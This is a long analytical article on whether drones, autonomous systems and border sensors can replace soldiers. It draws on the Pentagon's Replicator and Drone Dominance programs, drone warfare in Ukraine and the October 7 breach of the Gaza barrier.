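The Pentagon kept most of the systems it chose secret, but it confirmed the Switchblade 600 (a larger version of the Switchblade loitering munition), Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones, and another small drone, the C-100. It also hired seven companies to write software to control the systems and make them work together. To pay for this, it asked to shift $300 million from its 2023 budget, obtained $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025.

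By the deadline in August 2025, the program had apparently fielded hundreds of systems, though the exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). T.S. Allen, who had directed the program at the Defense Innovation Unit until a couple of months earlier, said that his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract, which he counted as "mission accomplished" (Aviation Today, 2025). Other supporters say that the real purpose was to teach the Pentagon to buy new equipment faster. It may have done that, but the drones still on order could not yet have replaced any troops.

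The causes of the shortfall are less clear than its size. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's purchasing system could meet such a schedule only in very limited circumstances. Some potential suppliers called the Pentagon's approach "very disorganized and confusing." These criticisms are consistent with the shortfall but don't prove what caused it. Production seems to have started late, since the Switchblade's maker announced only in December 2024, about eight months before the deadline, that it had begun deliveries for Replicator.

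The Congressional Research Service also asks how many people the military would need to operate thousands of uncrewed systems, and how many that would leave for other work. It presents this as a question for Congress and gives no estimate.

Replicator no longer exists as a separate program. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave its second half, defense against small drones, to the new Joint Interagency Task Force 401. That November, the Pentagon told The Washington Times that the rest had gone to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command.

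The Pentagon is planning a larger reorganization. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a small Pentagon office has until October 1, 2027 to prepare for the command, and that some of the powers Hegseth described may require new legislation.

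### Drone Dominance

The other program, Drone Dominance, buys simpler weapons in much larger quantities. It followed a June 2025 executive order and began that December with $1 billion. Military operators fly companies' drones in a series of four competitions called gauntlets, and the companies with the best scores receive the largest orders.

The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the War Department, originally planned to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to the US Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The first 30,000 would arrive by July 2026 at $5,000 each. The target later fell. In Senate testimony, West (2026), who now heads the Defense Innovation Unit, spoke of buying more than 200,000 by January 2028.

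Official statements and program records differ on how much of the first batch the Pentagon ordered. In a June 2026 Department of War announcement, an official said the department had ordered 30,000 drones. The program's public tracker showed 20,000 ordered that month, according to Breaking Defense (2026). By August 25 the tracker showed 22,320 ordered and 13,440 delivered, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026).

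The eleven companies were supposed to deliver everything within four and a half months. After more than five months only three had, and some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection. Inside Unmanned Systems says a parts shortage is the likely cause. American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese motors, batteries and chips that Russia and Ukraine rely on, and Western factories don't yet make enough of these parts.

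The American deliveries of 13,440 drones were small by the standards of the war in Ukraine. Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army assigned 560 drones a day to attacking supply routes, and at that rate the American deliveries would have lasted 24 days.

Larger orders followed the second competition. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports a plan to buy about 60,000 more drones. The two largest winners' shares were 14,000 and 8,000, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). The Neros model has terminal guidance, which automates only the final approach to the target, so it still needs an operator.

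Even if all these drones arrive, they may not replace many soldiers. The Pentagon wants to give attack drones to every squad. Like a grenade launcher, a drone gives the squad another weapon, and one of its members has to learn to fly it.

The size of the stock is also a poor guide to the number of operators. At the launch rate Shumlianskyi reports from Ukraine, a thousand operators working one eight-hour shift a day could use up 200,000 drones in four to six days. An army with that many drones might have a few hundred operators or tens of thousands, depending on how long and how intensely it expected to fight.

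### More drones and more soldiers

Congress sets the maximum size of each service every year. The table uses the figures for full-time personnel in the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The combined totals for 2023 to 2025 are the sums of the five services' figures.

| Fiscal year | Army | All five services | Drone programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 452,000 | 1,316,900 | Replicator announced |
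| 2024 | 445,000 | 1,284,500 | First Replicator systems selected |
| 2025 | 442,300 | 1,276,700 | Hundreds delivered |
| 2026 | 454,000 | 1,302,800 | 13,440 attack drones delivered by August 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | 469,000 | 1,342,900 | About 60,000 more planned |

Drones had little to do with the recent fall and rise in troop numbers. The numbers fell while the military had few of these drones and rose as it bought more, the opposite of what would happen if drones were replacing troops. The largest recent cut to the Army, 33,000 soldiers, came between 2022 and 2023, before Hicks announced the drone program.

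A shortage of recruits probably explains more of the decline. In 2023 the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended lower troop numbers than the services had requested, arguing that targets they couldn't reach would encourage "quantity over quality in recruiting." The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear how much the same concern influenced earlier cuts. Recruiting then improved, and the Army met its 2025 goal months ahead of schedule. The Army shrank when it couldn't find enough recruits and grew again when it could, so its stock of drones probably didn't determine its size.

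The US Army wants to concentrate its 2027 increase of 15,000 soldiers on air defense, artillery, cyber operations and defenses against drones. By August 2026 the House had passed the requested numbers and a Senate committee had approved them. The Army's *Army unveils FY27 budget request focused on Soldiers and transformation* reports a request for 18,300 more soldiers, including reserves, and 28.7 percent more money for equipment purchases.

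Some of those people will be needed because other armies have drones too. On November 4, 2026, the Pentagon announced a shipment of more than 1,300 attack drones and over 24,000 systems for stopping enemy drones to American forces in the Middle East, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ chuyển hàng chục nghìn hệ thống không người lái*. The larger figure may include single interceptors, so it can't be used to work out how many people are needed, but someone has to operate, load or maintain most of that equipment.

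The Army is also creating more posts for specialists. On October 1, 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). His order also authorizes more drone specialists and robotics technicians in the units that use such equipment (ExecutiveGov, *Army to Establish Futures & Autonomous Systems Command*). The ExecutiveGov article doesn't give the number of these posts or specify whether they would add to a unit's existing ones or replace some of them. The second detail matters more for judging whether machines are replacing troops.

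Experiments that the Army announced in October could provide a better test than its total size. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) lists units that will rely on autonomous equipment, including a company for breaching obstacles, an armored reconnaissance company and an artillery battery. The equipment would be substituting for soldiers if, for example, the breaching company cleared the same minefields as an ordinary engineer company with half the soldiers, and the other half weren't needed to repair the equipment.

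### The brigade of 3,000

American generals have expected robots to replace soldiers before. McKelvy's *US Army Studying Replacing Soldiers With Robots* reproduces press reports from January 2014 about General Robert Cone, then head of the Army's training and doctrine command. Cone said the Army was considering cutting the brigade combat team, its main fighting unit, from about 4,000 soldiers to 3,000 and using robots to make up for the loss.

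His reasons were largely financial. He called people "our major cost" and noted that the Navy had put smaller crews on its ships. One of his ideas was to have uncrewed vehicles follow crewed ones, since a vehicle with nobody inside needs less armor. General John Campbell, the Army's vice chief of staff, wanted to go further. He expected brigades to grow to about 4,500 soldiers and hoped eventually to get the same capability or more from 3,000. That is a cut of a third, the same share of frontline troops that Ukraine's Third Army Corps hopes to replace with robots.

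At first the Army reorganized differently, planning to cut its brigades from 45 to 33 and move some of the soldiers into the remaining brigades, each of which would gain a third maneuver battalion, engineers and artillery. Congress meanwhile cut the Army's authorized size from 520,000 in 2014 to 475,000 in 2016, as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down and budgets tightened. The smaller head count was therefore not by itself evidence that robots were replacing soldiers. The press had also predicted that the Army would shrink to 420,000 by 2019, but Congress authorized 487,500 for that year.

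More recently the Army has begun turning its infantry brigades into smaller "mobile" brigades with light vehicles and more drones. Part of the reduction comes from moving artillery, engineers and support troops up to the division, the next larger unit, where those soldiers still have to do their jobs. So although the new brigades resemble what Cone had in mind, their size is a poor measure of how many people robots have replaced.

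It may also be too early to judge the most cautious of the 2014 forecasts. Lieutenant General Keith Walker, who oversaw much of the Army's modernization, said the fundamental change would come between 2030 and 2040 and would require a scientific breakthrough.

### Shrinking populations

Some countries may have a stronger reason to automate than the United States. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that Russia and China will push military AI hard because their shrinking working-age populations will leave them fewer people to recruit. They add that such governments have reason to fear their own soldiers. The argument is plausible, but Hill and Gerras give no population figures or evidence of what the two countries have bought.

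Russia is investing heavily in drones, but in 2024 it also raised the authorized strength of its armed forces to 1.5 million soldiers. Its drone branch also needs people.

China cut its forces by 300,000 between 2015 and 2018, before the war in Ukraine made cheap attack drones a priority. The cut fell mainly on the army, while the navy and missile forces gained importance. China has about two million people in uniform and more than 800 million of working age, so it is not about to run out of potential soldiers. Smaller generations will probably make recruits more expensive, since the military has to compete with employers for them, which gives China a reason to automate gradually rather than urgently.

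Democracies with low birth rates face the same pressure, and some are seeking both more drones and more soldiers. Taiwan lengthened its compulsory military service from four months to a year in 2024, and in 2025 it asked manufacturers for nearly 50,000 drones. Germany is buying loitering munitions while trying to expand its active force from roughly 180,000 soldiers to about 260,000 by 2035. Both governments are reacting to a greater threat from a neighbor, which can easily increase the need for troops by more than drones might reduce it.

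South Korea comes closest to the pattern that Hill and Gerras describe, although it is a democracy. Its active forces shrank by about 20 percent in six years, to 450,000 in July 2025, largely because there were fewer young men to conscript. The government wants robots, drones and sensors to make up for the lost troops. But the force shrank before the machines were ready, and the defense ministry said it was about 50,000 troops short.

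## How much human work keeps drones effective against a learning enemy?

A country that wants drones to make up for missing soldiers has to keep changing the drones, because the enemy learns to stop them. In Ukraine, a drone that works today may fail within weeks or months. Keeping a fleet effective takes technicians, engineers, factory workers and instructors, most of whom don't appear in counts of drone crews. People still do most of this work, though software now does some of it.

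A weapon that still works as designed can lose most of its value when the enemy learns to counter it. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) cites Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) figures for the GMLRS, a guided rocket that Ukraine fires from Western launchers. The rocket hit its target 70 percent of the time in 2022, 30 percent in 2023–24 and about 8 percent in 2025, a fall of roughly half each year on average. It relies partly on GPS, which Russia jams. Ukraine may also have fired at harder targets in later years, so countermeasures probably don't explain the whole decline.

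### From radio to cable

Ukraine pioneered the use of racing drones as first-person-view (FPV) attack weapons, and Russia quickly copied it, according to CNAS, a Washington think tank. The first FPVs received commands and sent back video by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses control of the drone or its video. By late 2023, Ukraine was losing an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 drones of all kinds a month, Breaking Defense reported.

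Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months on an FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he uses the team's records to report that it hit the target on 43 percent of its flights and that Russian jamming brought down 31 percent. If the jammed drones had done as well as the rest, the hit rate would have been 62 percent.

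At a 43 percent hit rate, the team launched 2.3 drones for every hit. About a quarter of its drones had faults that kept them from taking off. Counting those, it used up to three drones per hit, though technicians could repair some of the faulty ones. Most flights attacked something that a mortar or another drone had already hit, so the number of drones per new target was much higher. These figures come from a single team on a difficult part of the front, whose commanders sometimes insisted on flights that were almost certain to meet jamming.

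Engineers can respond to jamming by moving a drone's radio link to other frequencies or making it switch rapidly among several. Jajcay found such switching rare in mid-2025. That September, Euromaidan Press' *Leader of Russia's most elite drone unit identified* (2025) reported that drones from Rubicon, Russia's elite drone organization, used rapid frequency shifts to get around Ukrainian jammers. The side doing the jamming then needs jammers that cover the new frequencies, and someone has to keep those jammers from bringing down friendly drones. About 3 percent of Jajcay's flights failed because nobody had warned his team that Ukrainian jammers would be on.

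A fiber-optic drone avoids jamming because its commands and video travel through a thin cable that it unwinds as it flies. By the summer of 2025, about a fifth of the drones that Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army assigned to supply routes each day were fiber-optic (111 of 560), according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that cable control has severely limited what jamming can do against drones.

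But the cable can snag, and it prevents the drone from circling a target or doubling back. Jajcay knew several pilots who resisted using fiber-optic drones for these reasons. The price of a 50-kilometer spool has also risen from around $300 to about $2,500, The Kyiv Independent reports, while a radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350. The price has made it harder for Russian units to use fiber-optic drones in large numbers. An army short of fiber-optic drones still needs radio-controlled ones and people who can deal with jamming.

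### Nets, interceptors and terminal guidance

Jamming can't stop a fiber-optic drone, so defenders have to block it, destroy it or cut its cable. Both armies hang nets over roads and positions near the front. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes Ukrainian guns dug into tree lines behind mesh screens, which the crews open only to fire. He also reports that suitably modified armored vehicles can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. A hit rate therefore overstates what drones achieve against protected targets. Soldiers have to put up the nets and mend them after attacks, often within range of enemy drones.

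Other crews fly interceptor drones into enemy drones. Russia's 6th Combined Arms Army gave interceptors to some of the 100 or more drone crews covering the first 5 kilometers behind the Ukrainian line. A full-strength Rubicon detachment has 474 people, 29 of whom counter enemy drones with radar, jammers and radio receivers, according to FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026).

Long-range drones also have to get past fighter jets and missiles. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026) describes a Ukrainian defense that combines Western jets, other modified aircraft and dispersed air defense teams. Russia's defenses also stop most of Ukraine's long-range drones. When Ukraine launches 100 to 150 drones at a well-protected target, about 10 arrive, RUSI found, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). At RUSI's prices of $20,000 to $80,000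 per drone, the 10 to 15 drones launched for each arrival cost $200,000 to $1.2 million, and the damage is often negligible.

Terminal guidance is another way around jamming. Bondar estimated in March 2025 that automation raised hit rates several times over, but the Ukrainian operators Watling interviewed that year were far less enthusiastic. A weapons officer in a drone regiment said his pilots would never use automatic lock while they still had video, because against most targets it caused a "massive reduction in effectiveness." Operators found it useful, however, against air defense systems, antennas and other drones, which have fairly regular outlines.

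The two accounts are partly compatible. A drone with automatic guidance may perform much better than one that has lost its link, but much worse than one flown by a skilled pilot with a clear picture. If so, the gain in Bondar's estimate applies mainly where jamming is heavy or the target is easy to track. That gain will shrink if Russia finds ways to confuse the tracking software.

### How long an advantage lasts

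Estimates of the cycle range from two weeks to six months, partly because they measure different things. Specialists at the electronic warfare conference that Breaking Defense covered in late 2023 said equipment needed an upgrade about every eight weeks. Samuel Bendett of the research organization CNA told CEPA that the two armies developed new drones and defenses in cycles of two weeks to three months. Matlack and Gill (2026) write in *Teaching the humans in the loop* that a drone built today will be vulnerable to new countermeasures in six months.

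Copying a whole innovation takes longer than modifying a radio. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) found that Russian changes followed Ukrainian ones by three to six months. Russia moves faster with a weapon it already mass-produces. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, a study of Russia's version of the Shahed drone, describes a cycle of weeks in which Russian forces improvise a change, test it in combat, and either standardize it or drop it.

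Each army's improvements partly cancel out the other's, as happened with machine guns. Around the end of 2025, The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* reported that Ukraine had effectively lost its advantage in drones. By the following spring, according to the American think tank CFR, Ukraine was again disrupting Russian command and supply, partly by striking jamming and radar sites.

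### Who does the work

Crews are usually the first to notice that something has stopped working, but they may not know why. A drone can crash because of a new jammer, bad weather, a faulty receiver or pilot error, and someone has to compare many flights to find the cause. Matlack and Gill report that the best manufacturers in Ukraine run support lines around the clock. Support staff advise crews during combat operations, then sort each problem and pass it to the people responsible for design, production or training.

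Workshops make many of the smaller changes. In *Speed and Risk* (2026), a technician in central Ukraine says that Ukrainian technicians put electronics in the hollow plastic core of a fiber-optic cable spool, while the Russians fill it with explosives. Workshops also update software, fix faulty drones and strip those beyond repair for parts.

FPRI's figures for Rubicon give a rare count of the people behind a drone force. Rubicon had about 5,000 people in the spring of 2026. Around 175 worked at headquarters, 270 in departments that included research and development, and 700 in training and support. The engineers' groups worked on software, computer vision, jamming and captured equipment, among other things. In a standard detachment, about 280 of the 474 posts were in groups that flew drones. If all of Rubicon's combat units had that mix, a little under half of its people were in flying groups.

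That count leaves out the factories. More than 2,000 manufacturers and software companies supply Ukraine's military or are trying to, and Matlack and Gill expect the country to produce seven million drones in 2026. If each drone took three hours to assemble and test (an invented figure), that would take nearly 12,000 full-time workers, not counting the people who made the motors, batteries and chips. Frequent design changes add work because a factory has to find new parts and test each new version.

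New equipment also creates work for instructors. At one Ukrainian center, the first course for drone pilots lasts five weeks. Its instructors are told to spend two or three days a month practicing with experienced operators to keep their lessons current. Three large nonprofit organizations have trained more than 250,000 people since 2022 in piloting, drone engineering, mission planning and related skills. In October 2025 Ukraine lengthened basic training for all recruits, not only drone pilots, to teach them how to counter enemy drones.

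### Rubicon's hunt for drone crews

Russia's defense minister set up Rubicon in August 2024. Its units attack supply routes and hunt Ukrainian drone pilots. They use surveillance drones and radio receivers to find pilots up to 10 kilometers from the front, according to a Financial Times report summarized by prm.ua. Pilots who control their drones by cable instead of radio are harder to find, but Watling says the Russians can locate them too.

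Rubicon can weaken the defense without killing pilots, by forcing them back. Watling reports that most FPV kills happen within 3 kilometers either side of Ukraine's forward positions. A pilot who has to move several kilometers back can't reach as far beyond the line.

Euromaidan Press' *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* (2026) reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. This is weak evidence because the article doesn't name the brigade or the source of the figure. But Ukrainian soldiers in Donetsk Oblast agree that losing operators significantly weakened the defense, especially around Pokrovsk. That effect is hard to separate from the effect of Rubicon's attacks on supplies. Brigades near Kostyantynivka told FPRI that they had to give up some positions once they could no longer resupply the infantry or drone crews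 there.

Russia's Rubicon center claimed to have hit 5.7 times as many targets in March 2026 as in March 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s Rubicon center claims it ramped up kill rate of Ukrainian forces* (2026). Over about the same period, its personnel grew from 1,450 to 5,000, a factor of 3.4. If the claim is accurate, the larger staff accounted for most of the increase in hits, and hits per person rose by about two-thirds.

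A Ukrainian operator told Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) that pilots, unlike drones, are hard to replace. Matlack and Gill often heard in interviews that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot, but that figure is an impression, and some of the people who gave it sell drones or training. The way both armies recruit is better evidence that skilled drone crews are scarce. Rubicon took drone teams from ordinary Russian units and lowered its standards to grow. Ukraine's Drone Line took many of the best pilots from front-line brigades, temporarily weakening those brigades.

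Weapons are in short supply as well as skilled operators. Watling saw Ukrainian crews find far more targets than they could hit, which senior officers blamed on a lack of other weapons to use alongside FPV drones.

Ukraine also targets Russian drone crews. On September 18, 2026, its Third Army Corps said that heavy losses during Operation Vivaldi had forced Russia to withdraw Rubicon drone units from northern Donetsk Oblast. On November 7, Ukrainian forces struck a Rubicon base in occupied Berdiansk, 107 kilometers behind the front, and claimed to have killed specialists who trained other operators, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory* (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces strike Russian elite 'Rubicon' drone unit deployment site* describes a later attack on Rubicon's living quarters and workshops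 in Russia's Kursk Oblast. At the end of the month, Ukraine reported hitting a pilot-training base in Berdiansk and possibly killing more than 30 people, a claim The Kyiv Independent could not verify (*'Over 30 killed'*). Ukraine's decision to send drones so far to kill trainers and technicians suggests that its commanders thought Russia could not easily replace them.

### Can software do the adapting?

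Software can already make some changes faster than any engineer. For example, a radio that switches frequencies automatically responds to jamming in a fraction of a second. But it can only use the frequencies it was built for. Once the enemy can jam all of those, engineers have to design a new radio and technicians have to install it. The table separates the parts of the cycle.

| Step | What software can do | What people still do |
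|---|---|---|
| Noticing a failure | Record flights and results | Work out the cause |
| Changing frequency | Switch within the radio's range | Design, build and install radios for a new range |
| Updating target recognition | Adjust the model to new images | Choose the problem, label images and test the result |
| Changing the airframe or explosive | Help with calculations and drawings | Build prototypes, fly them and set up production |
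| Teaching the crews | Run simulators | Learn the enemy's new methods and revise the course |

Target recognition has advanced the most. In March 2026, Ukraine gave allies and companies a way to train AI models on its combat footage. The Ministry of Defence says in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* that the data includes millions of labeled images from tens of thousands of combat flights and is continuously updated. Models trained on the data already identify targets in the army's Delta system. An official told UNITED24 Media that developers send their training code to a secure platform and cannot copy the footage.

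Once the images are ready, the computer trains the model without further help, but preparing them takes much longer. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer who builds drone software for Ukraine's National Guard said that labeling and cleaning data, along with the training itself, is always the most expensive and time-consuming part. Another developer said that each situation needs its own training and tests, because tracking a small quadcopter at night is a different problem from spotting a Shahed far away in daylight. An existing model could save time by suggesting labels for people to correct, but it would be least reliable on equipment the enemy has just introduced, when a quick update matters most.

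There is much less evidence that AI designs new drones. Rubicon has groups for artificial intelligence and software, but FPRI does not describe any drone or countermeasure that AI designed. Engineers may well use AI to write code or compare designs, which could shorten their part of the cycle. They would still have to test the result against real jammers and pilots. Terminal guidance, for example, disappointed many of the people who used it despite its excellent estimated hit rates.

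If all these people disappeared, working drones could still switch frequencies and recognize familiar targets for a while, but they would lose effectiveness as the enemy changed its jammers, nets and vehicles. Based on estimates from Ukraine, this decline could begin within two weeks and would probably be serious within six months, even if the drones could launch and recharge themselves.

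## Can sensors and remote guns guard a border without soldiers?

Cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns let a few soldiers watch a long border and stop individuals or small groups who try to cross it. But these systems still depend on troops who can get to a breach in time. On October 7, 2023, thousands of attackers from Gaza broke through a barrier that had cost Israel $1.1 billion. They disabled many of its cameras and guns, and Israel had few soldiers behind it to stop them. Reinforcements took hours to arrive.

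### How an automated perimeter works

An automated perimeter has five parts.

- **Barrier:** A fence or wall slows intruders down.
- **Sensors:** Cameras, radar and ground sensors detect movement.
- **Observers:** People at screens work out whether the movement is a goat, a farmer or an armed group.
- **Remote weapons:** An observer fires a gun on a tower from a control room.
- **Reserve:** Soldiers or police go to the spot and arrest or fight whoever is there.

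A barrier only buys time, since people with explosives or a bulldozer will eventually get through. The perimeter works if

time from first detection to breach > time to recognize the threat + time for the reserve to arrive

Suppose cameras spot a group five minutes before it reaches a fence that takes 15 minutes to break through. If observers need three minutes to identify the group and a reserve of soldiers needs 12 to get there, the reserve arrives with five minutes to spare. If the reserve needs an hour, only the remote guns can stop the group in time. The reserve also has to be strong enough to win when it arrives, so its size depends on the enemy, not the quality of the cameras.

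### How false alarms create work

Wind, animals and farmers set off sensors, and someone has to check each alarm. The time this takes each day is the number of alarms multiplied by the time per check.

Suppose a 65-kilometer border produces one false alarm per kilometer per hour, or 1,560 a day, and an observer needs three minutes to check each one on screen. For one alarm in 20, the observer can't tell the cause and sends four soldiers, who are away for 45 minutes. The table shows the daily work before and after the army adds software that dismisses 90 percent of the alarms but none of the doubtful ones. All the rates are invented.

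| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that observers check | 1,560 | 156 |
| Observers' hours | 78 | 8 |
| Patrols | 78 | 78 |
| Soldiers' hours on patrol | 234 | 234 |
| **Eight-hour shifts** | **39** | **30** |

The software removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but less than a quarter of the work, because patrols account for most of the work. Cameras good enough to settle half of the doubtful cases would save more, cutting the total to about 16 shifts.

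False alarms also make observers less watchful. If only one alarm in 1,560 were real, an observer who ignored every alarm would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

### The barrier around Gaza

Israel completed its barrier along the Gaza border in December 2021 after three and a half years of work. It is 65 kilometers long and combines an underground wall against tunnels, a fence more than 6 meters high and hundreds of cameras, radars and other sensors, according to Ynet's *Israel announces completion of underground Gaza border barrier*. Before the October 2023 attack, people saw this border as a model of how sensors and machine learning could replace some guards without weakening security, according to The Conversation.

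Israel had used remote guns along the Gaza fence since 2008, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*. PBS's *Failure at the Fence* describes .50-caliber machine guns on towers every few hundred yards. The soldiers who fired them were field observers, most of them young women, who also watched the cameras. In 2016, Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* described soldiers watching the screens around the clock at Nahal Oz, a base next to the border. A former observer told PBS that she had to see a weapon and a threat clearly before acting, and that observers usually fired near people approaching the fence to scare them away. The system was remote-controlled rather than autonomous, because people recognized the targets and decided whether to shoot.

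The underground part seems to have worked. Israel's defense ministry says the barrier disrupted more than 30 tunnels and stopped new ones, and Israel National News reports that the attackers used no tunnels on October 7. They crossed above ground, where Israel had spent much less. According to an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12, summarized in The Jerusalem Post, the fence received 122 million shekels of an estimated 5 billion budget, or about 2.4 percent. A senior officer told N12 that the fence was meant only to delay attackers by 15 minutes.

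### October 7, 2023

Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, began the attack at about 6:30 a.m. with a rocket barrage. The table is based on the military's inquiry into its operations staff, as reported in Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*.

| Time | Attackers who had crossed | Israeli response |
|---|---|---|
| 6:38 | | Gaza Division raises its highest infiltration alert, expecting about 70 attackers |
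| 7:00 | 1,175 | Regional command knows of 15 incidents |
| 7:30 | | First units arrive from the Egyptian border |
| 8:00 | | Headquarters decides to send two-thirds of the West Bank Division's security forces |
| 9:00 | about 1,775 | |
| 9:40 | | Commanders order air strikes on anyone moving within a kilometer of the fence |
| 12:00 | about 5,500 | |
| 13:00 | | Israeli forces have largely halted the attack |

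The attackers opened 114 gaps in the fence. They killed about 1,200 people that day and took 251 to Gaza as hostages. The inquiries and the reporting on them point to disabled equipment, ignored warnings, slow reserves and thin forces as causes of the defense's collapse.

### Disabled cameras and guns

Hamas drones dropped explosives on communication towers and remote guns while snipers shot at cameras, according to The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*. An observer at the Kissufim base said her unit eventually could no longer see the border. Dany Tirza, a former head of the military's fence administration, told PBS that the whole area depended on one command system, which the attackers cut. Helicopters arrived but could not shoot, he said, because nobody on the ground could tell the pilots who was who.

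The attack did not disable all the remote guns. PBS verified videos of attacks on at least two gun towers but could not tell how badly the towers were damaged. It also found footage of another gun firing at fighters near Kissufim. According to Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost*, colleagues told Isabella Sanger that all five of the outpost's remote guns were down, but she tested them, found one that worked and used it to kill attackers who were trying to escape. Israel Hayom (2025) cites a source who said that Hamas's suicide drones caused no significant damage, though these may not be the drones that dropped explosives on the towers.

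Some equipment had failed before the attack. PBS found that three of seven surveillance balloons were out of service. Israel National News reported that the military's inquiry into the observers' work counted two of five.

The best evidence that failing to see the attackers was not the main problem comes from Nahal Oz. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that an observer there saw the first attackers at 6:31, before they broke through the fence, and another reported the first explosion two minutes later. By 6:42 their commander had given all forces in the area a full account of where the attackers were, but the base still fell.

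### Ignored warnings

Israeli intelligence had received a detailed Hamas plan for a mass invasion above ground. Field observers had also reported unusual movements near the fence. Their reports reached the division's command and its intelligence officer, who did not interpret them as preparations for an attack. N12 reported that Hamas tested ways through the fence in the weeks before the attack and blew up one of the fence's structural beams a week before it, and that the military did not respond.

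Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that one military inquiry concluded nobody, even at the lowest intelligence level, had detected any sign of the attack in advance. That is hard to reconcile with the observers' reports unless it means that nobody recognized the signs. Lappin quotes an expert panel that reviewed 25 inquiries and found that the surprise did not come from a lack of information, "quite the opposite". More cameras would not have solved this problem, because the same officers would have been interpreting the footage.

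### Slow reserves

Hamas planned to capture the Nahal Oz base within 15 minutes, the time it calculated a tank would take to get there. Two tank crews already at the base joined the fight at 6:46 a.m., 15 minutes after the first sighting, but then drove on toward the border as their training required. The fence had delayed the attackers for 15 minutes, but the first reinforcements from naval commandos and a police counterterrorism unit did not begin arriving until 1:30 p.m., seven hours after the first sighting.

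One of the division's emergency reserve battalions was training in the Golan Heights, at the other end of the country. At 8:29 headquarters was receiving reports of only 55 percent of the incidents under way in border communities. The General Staff did not realize that the Gaza Division had collapsed, according to JTA's *The IDF just released its report on Oct. 7* (2025). The Jerusalem Post attributes much of the reserves' delay to chaos at headquarters and to commanders who would not accept that they had been beaten. The attack on the equipment probably added to the chaos and the delay by damaging communications.

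### Did the barrier lead Israel to use fewer troops?

The operations inquiry counted 671 soldiers in 14 companies on the Gaza border that morning, while JTA gives 767. That is 10 to 12 soldiers per kilometer, more than the six infantry per kilometer on Ukraine's thinnest sectors, but Ukraine's infantry have a deep belt of drones and mines around them. Some of the Israeli villages were less than a mile from the fence.

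The military's own inquiries found that confidence in the barrier had led to fewer troops along the border, Zitun reports. Four senior security officials gave The New York Times a similar account within days of the attack, according to The Times of Israel. A former chief engineering officer who investigated the failure compared the barrier to France's Maginot Line, saying that long, expensive projects create excessive confidence.

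But other decisions also thinned the force. Nahal Oz had 162 soldiers, about half its weekday number, because a policy let more of them go home on weekends. That policy was about five years old when Ynet described it in early 2025, so it began before the barrier was completed. The base had one sentry at a guard post, and only 91 of its soldiers carried weapons. The army had also sent troops to the West Bank, including two commando companies that moved there two days before the attack. A military spokesman quoted in Dawn said this did not change the number of soldiers on routine duty at the Gaza border. Budget limits on tank use also reduced readiness.

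The operations inquiry called the deployment reasonable because nobody had considered a large invasion realistic. That judgment carries little weight, since the review panel later graded the inquiry as one of five unfit for learning, according to Ynet. Still, the failure to expect a large invasion was probably the larger cause. The regional command's worst case was 70 attackers crossing at two places, and 671 soldiers would have been plenty against that many, even with an ordinary fence.

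The barrier and the low estimate of the threat reinforced each other, because planners assumed they could contain any attack at the fence. Ynet and JTA do not report how many soldiers guarded the line before 2021, so their accounts do not show how many the barrier replaced. Doubling the force to 1,342 would have given Israel more soldiers than there were attackers in the first half hour, but they would still have had to cover 65 kilometers against attackers who chose where to concentrate.

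### How Israel has guarded the line since

Israel kept the technology and added soldiers. In December 2024 the military decided to give every field observer a rifle and move the observers' bases back from the borders, according to The Jewish Press (2024). The inquiry into Nahal Oz recommended trenches, more armored buildings and mandatory defense standards for border outposts.

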